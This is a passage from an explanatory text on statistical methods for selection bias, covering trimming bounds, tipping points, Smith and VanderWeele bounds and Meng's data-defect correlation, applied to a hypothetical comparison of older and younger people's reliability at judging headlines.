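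Despite these objections, the trimmed interval can support a narrower claim. If the 600 younger participants are the most willing 60% of their group, they include the most willing 30%. The interval then bounds the gap between the most willing 30% of younger people and the most willing 30% of older people, but not the gap between the two generations as a whole. Reply order provides a rough check on this gap. If 70% of the first 300 younger people to reply were reliable, the gap between equally willing volunteers would be about 4 points.

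Trimming can give clear results in the experiments it was designed for. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment in which fewer people in the treated group than in the control group produced a document to score. On one task, the treatment changed scores by an estimated −4.96. After trimming 23.7% of the control group, the bounds were −7.01 and −3.34, so the effect was negative across the whole range. On another task, the estimate was +0.77 and the bounds were −1.58 and +1.90, so the effect could have been in either direction. The monotonicity assumption was also less certain for that task.

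Recent papers relax or extend the method. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) lets the direction of the effect on participation differ with people's background characteristics, after finding signs in real data that a single direction may not hold for everyone. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) replaces the strict rule with a looser, probabilistic one. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) extends trimming to results more complex than a single number, but still assumes random assignment and monotonicity. None of these papers removes the problem that researchers cannot assign age.

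### The tipping point

Bounds give every value the true difference could take, while a tipping point is the amount of differential selection that would make a particular conclusion false. For a gap between two shares, the tipping point takes only a few lines to derive.

Suppose reliable older people are *k* times as likely to take part as unreliable older people. As with the science quiz, selection then multiplies the odds of finding a reliable person:

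odds among older participants = *k*(older) × odds among all older people

The same holds for younger people with their own *k*. Dividing one equation by the other gives

odds ratio in the sample = [*k*(older) ÷ *k*(younger)] × odds ratio in the population

If the two populations are equally reliable, the odds ratio in the population is 1. The whole of the sample's odds ratio must then come from selection:

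*k*(older) ÷ *k*(younger) = (222 ÷ 78) ÷ (396 ÷ 204) = 2.85 ÷ 1.94 = 1.47

The gap therefore disappears if reliability raises the chance of joining 1.47 times as much among older people as among younger people. Only this ratio matters, so reliability could multiply the chance of joining by 1.47 for older people and 1 for younger people, by 2.93 and 2, or by 1 and 0.68. In the last case, the older participants would be typical of their age group and the younger ones would be unusually unreliable for theirs.

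The table assumes that the younger participants are typical of their group and varies the selection among older people.

| *k*(older) ÷ *k*(younger) | Reliable older people who take part | Unreliable older people who take part | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | +8 |
| 1.1 | 30.8% | 28.0% | +6.1 |
| 1.3 | 32.3% | 24.9% | +2.6 |
| 1.47 | 33.6% | 22.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 18.9% | −7.3 |

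A difference of 11 percentage points between the joining rates of reliable and unreliable older people is enough to create the whole gap. A smaller difference would be enough to leave a gap that chance could explain. The 95% interval around the odds ratio of 1.47 runs from 1.08 to 2.00, so selection that inflated the ratio by a factor of only 1.08 would bring the lower limit down to 1.

Epidemiologists use the same correction. In *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies*, Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues (2026) divide the observed odds ratio by a "selection odds ratio", which they build from the chance of inclusion in each combination of group and outcome. They compared COVID-19 deaths among 240 hospital patients who used one of two types of inhaler. The sample left out people who fell severely ill but never reached hospital. Death records showed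 how many of those people had died but not how many had recovered, so the researchers tried several assumptions about the missing patients' odds of dying.

The odds ratio between the two types of inhaler was 1.07 when the odds of death were assumed to be the same outside hospital as inside. Doubling the odds outside hospital for users of one type raised the ratio to 1.28, and halving them lowered it to 0.81. Doubling them for users of both types barely changed the ratio (1.08), because selection of similar strength in both groups largely cancelled out.

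### Deciding whether a tipping point is plausible

A tipping point of 1.47 means little unless the researcher knows how strong differential selection usually is. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) notes that a sensitivity analysis shows what errors would follow from given assumptions, but not how plausible those assumptions are. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) warns that the bounds can also be far too loose if researchers pick values without evidence.

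Benchmarks are the best evidence because they show how strong selection was in cases where it could be checked. In Cooper and Farid's science quiz, differential selection by gender was about 1.3, though part of that may reflect the questionnaires. Selection of that strength would reduce the hypothetical gap from 8 points to 2.6. Selection could be stronger for another task or pair of groups.

*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* had the rarer advantage of data on both the people who agreed to have their health records linked and those who refused. The odds ratio between smoking and having one type of bowel examination was 0.69 for everybody and 0.76 for those who agreed, so selection had multiplied it by 1.10. The same bias in the headline study would leave a gap of about 6 points.

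Evidence about only one of the groups is harder to use, because the tipping point depends on the ratio between the two groups' *k* values. The strong link between memory and consent among British 77-year-olds makes a *k* of 1.47 among older people easy to believe, but if younger people's *k* were also 1.47, the gap would remain. The evidence in these cases is close enough to the tipping point that selection cannot safely be ruled out as the explanation for an 8-point gap from an ordinary online sample.

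When there is no benchmark, researchers can use a measured characteristic to judge how much an unmeasured one might matter. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) does this by leaving out a recorded variable and measuring its influence. Suppose that weighting each age group by education reduces the headline gap from 8 points to 6. An unmeasured trait would have to move the gap three times as far as education did to remove the rest. People who know the field can at least argue about whether interest in the news, for example, is three times as important as education.

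### Bounds for a hidden trait

The tipping point assumes that selection acts directly on reliability. More often, people join because of another trait associated with reliability, such as following the news closely. Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, calculate the largest error such a trait could cause. Their method uses ratios of shares rather than of odds, and here the ratio is 74 ÷ 66, or 1.12.

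Two numbers describe the trait within the older group. Let *a* be how many times as likely news followers are to be reliable as other people, and let *b* be how many times as common news followers are among participants as among non-participants. Selection can inflate the older group's share by a factor of at most

(*a* × *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

If both numbers are 1.5, the factor is 2.25 ÷ 2 = 1.125. Dividing 74% by 1.125 gives 65.8%, just below the younger participants' 66%, so a trait of this strength can't be ruled out as the source of the whole gap.

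The younger group has its own factor, which matters if selection made younger people look worse than they are. For this factor, *b* compares non-participants with participants. With *a* at 1.5 and *b* at 1.2, the factor is 1.8 ÷ 1.7 = 1.06. Multiplying the two groups' factors gives 1.19, so the true ratio could be as low as 1.12 ÷ 1.19 = 0.94, which would mean that younger people do better. If the researcher can argue that participants are more reliable than non-participants in both groups, the younger group's factor is not needed.

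Smith and VanderWeele also give a one-number summary, the value that all four numbers would need to reach if they were equal. For an observed ratio *R*, it is

√*R* + √(*R* − √*R*)

The value for the headline study is 1.31. If only the older group's factor counts, the formula becomes *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), which gives 1.49 for each of the two remaining numbers.

These are low thresholds. The threshold was much higher in Smith and VanderWeele's main example, a Brazilian study of Zika virus infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study included only pregnancies that ended in a birth. Its observed ratio was 73.1, which gave a threshold of 16.6. Hardly any behaviour or social condition is that strongly related to both selection and outcome, so selection could not plausibly explain the link. Demographic differences in judgement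 are seldom nearly as large, and modest selection can explain them.

Counting unreliable people instead of reliable ones changes the ratio to 34 ÷ 26, or 1.31, and the four-number threshold to 1.55, though the data are the same. A researcher therefore has to say which outcome the ratio describes. The bounds give the most that a trait of the stated strength could change the ratio, and the actual change may be much smaller. They also assume that, among people of the same age with the same value of the trait, taking part is unrelated to reliability.

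### The data-defect correlation

Meng's version of the error formula from the opening section multiplies the correlation between taking part and the score, which Meng calls the data-defect correlation, by √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) and by the standard deviation of the scores. Here *f* is the participation rate.

Suppose again that the true share is 66% in both age groups, so the error in the older group is 8 points. With 30% taking part, √(0.70 ÷ 0.30) is 1.53. The standard deviation is √(0.66 × 0.34), or 0.47. The correlation needed to produce that error is 0.08 ÷ (1.53 × 0.47), or about 0.11.

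If only one older person in a thousand had taken part, the square root would be 31.6 and the correlation needed would be 0.005. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) estimated a correlation of about the same size, but negative, between answering a large election survey and supporting Donald Trump in 2016.

A tiny correlation does not mean that selection is weak. In both versions of the headline study, reliable older people are 1.47 times as likely to take part as unreliable ones. The correlation is smaller in the second only because so few people take part. The ratio of participation rates is easier to interpret when judging whether a gap could be an artefact, since most people understand "half as likely again" much better than a correlation of 0.005.

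The correlation is more useful when researchers can measure it in one study and apply it to another. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* tries this with a survey of 60,000 people before the 2024 US election. The survey had already matched its respondents to the adult population, but this had not removed the bias. A correction based on the average correlation from 2016 and other information available before the vote cut the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5.

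A researcher comparing age groups could use the same approach by asking benchmark questions in one study, calculating a correlation for each group, and applying those correlations to similar questions in the next study. The election correction worked because the bias against Trump supporters was much the same eight years later. There is less reason to expect a stable bias on a platform whose membership can change in a week, and a correlation measured for a science quiz may not hold for questions about headlines.

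### When nobody knows how many people saw the task

The researcher in the hypothetical example knew that 1,000 people in each group had been invited. On a crowdsourcing platform, a researcher can see who took part but usually not who saw the task and skipped it.

The COVID-19 debate experiment shows why it matters how many people saw a study's listing. Only 650 of Prolific's 39,736 eligible members (1.6%) gave valid responses to the belief survey, but places run out, so most members may never have seen the listing. If 1,000 people saw it, 65% of them took part. Worst-case bounds on any opinion would then be 35 percentage points wide for the people who saw the listing and 98 points wide for everyone eligible.

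The reason someone is missing also affects which assumptions are believable. A member who was asleep when the places filled up may be much like those who took part, but one who read the title and decided the task looked difficult probably isn't. If older members log in less often, more of them will have never seen the task, and a low participation rate among them would be less worrying than it looks. The researcher can't tell members who never saw the task from those who turned it down without a count of who saw it.

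If the whole country is treated as the population, the participation rate is too low for Manski's bounds to be useful. With 300 participants out of 50 million older adults, the bounds run from practically 0 to practically 100%. Lee's method needs only relative rates for the trimming, so national population figures would be enough for that step, but they would not show that its monotonicity assumption holds. The tipping point and Smith and VanderWeele's threshold need no participation rates. They would be 1.47 and 1.31 whether the 300 older participants came from 1,000 people or from 50 million, which makes them the most practical choice for studies on MTurk's successors or Prolific.

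Platforms could help by reporting how many members of each age group saw a task, opened it, started it and finished it. Researchers can also invite everyone from an earlier study that included a few headlines, so that they know how many people could have taken part. Suppose that 60% of the reliable and 45% of the unreliable older people return, compared with 60% and 55% of the younger ones. Differential selection at this stage is then (60 ÷ 45) ÷ (60 ÷ 55), or 1.22. Researchers can compare this measured value with the tipping point, although it covers only selection between the two studies and leaves out how people came to join the platform.
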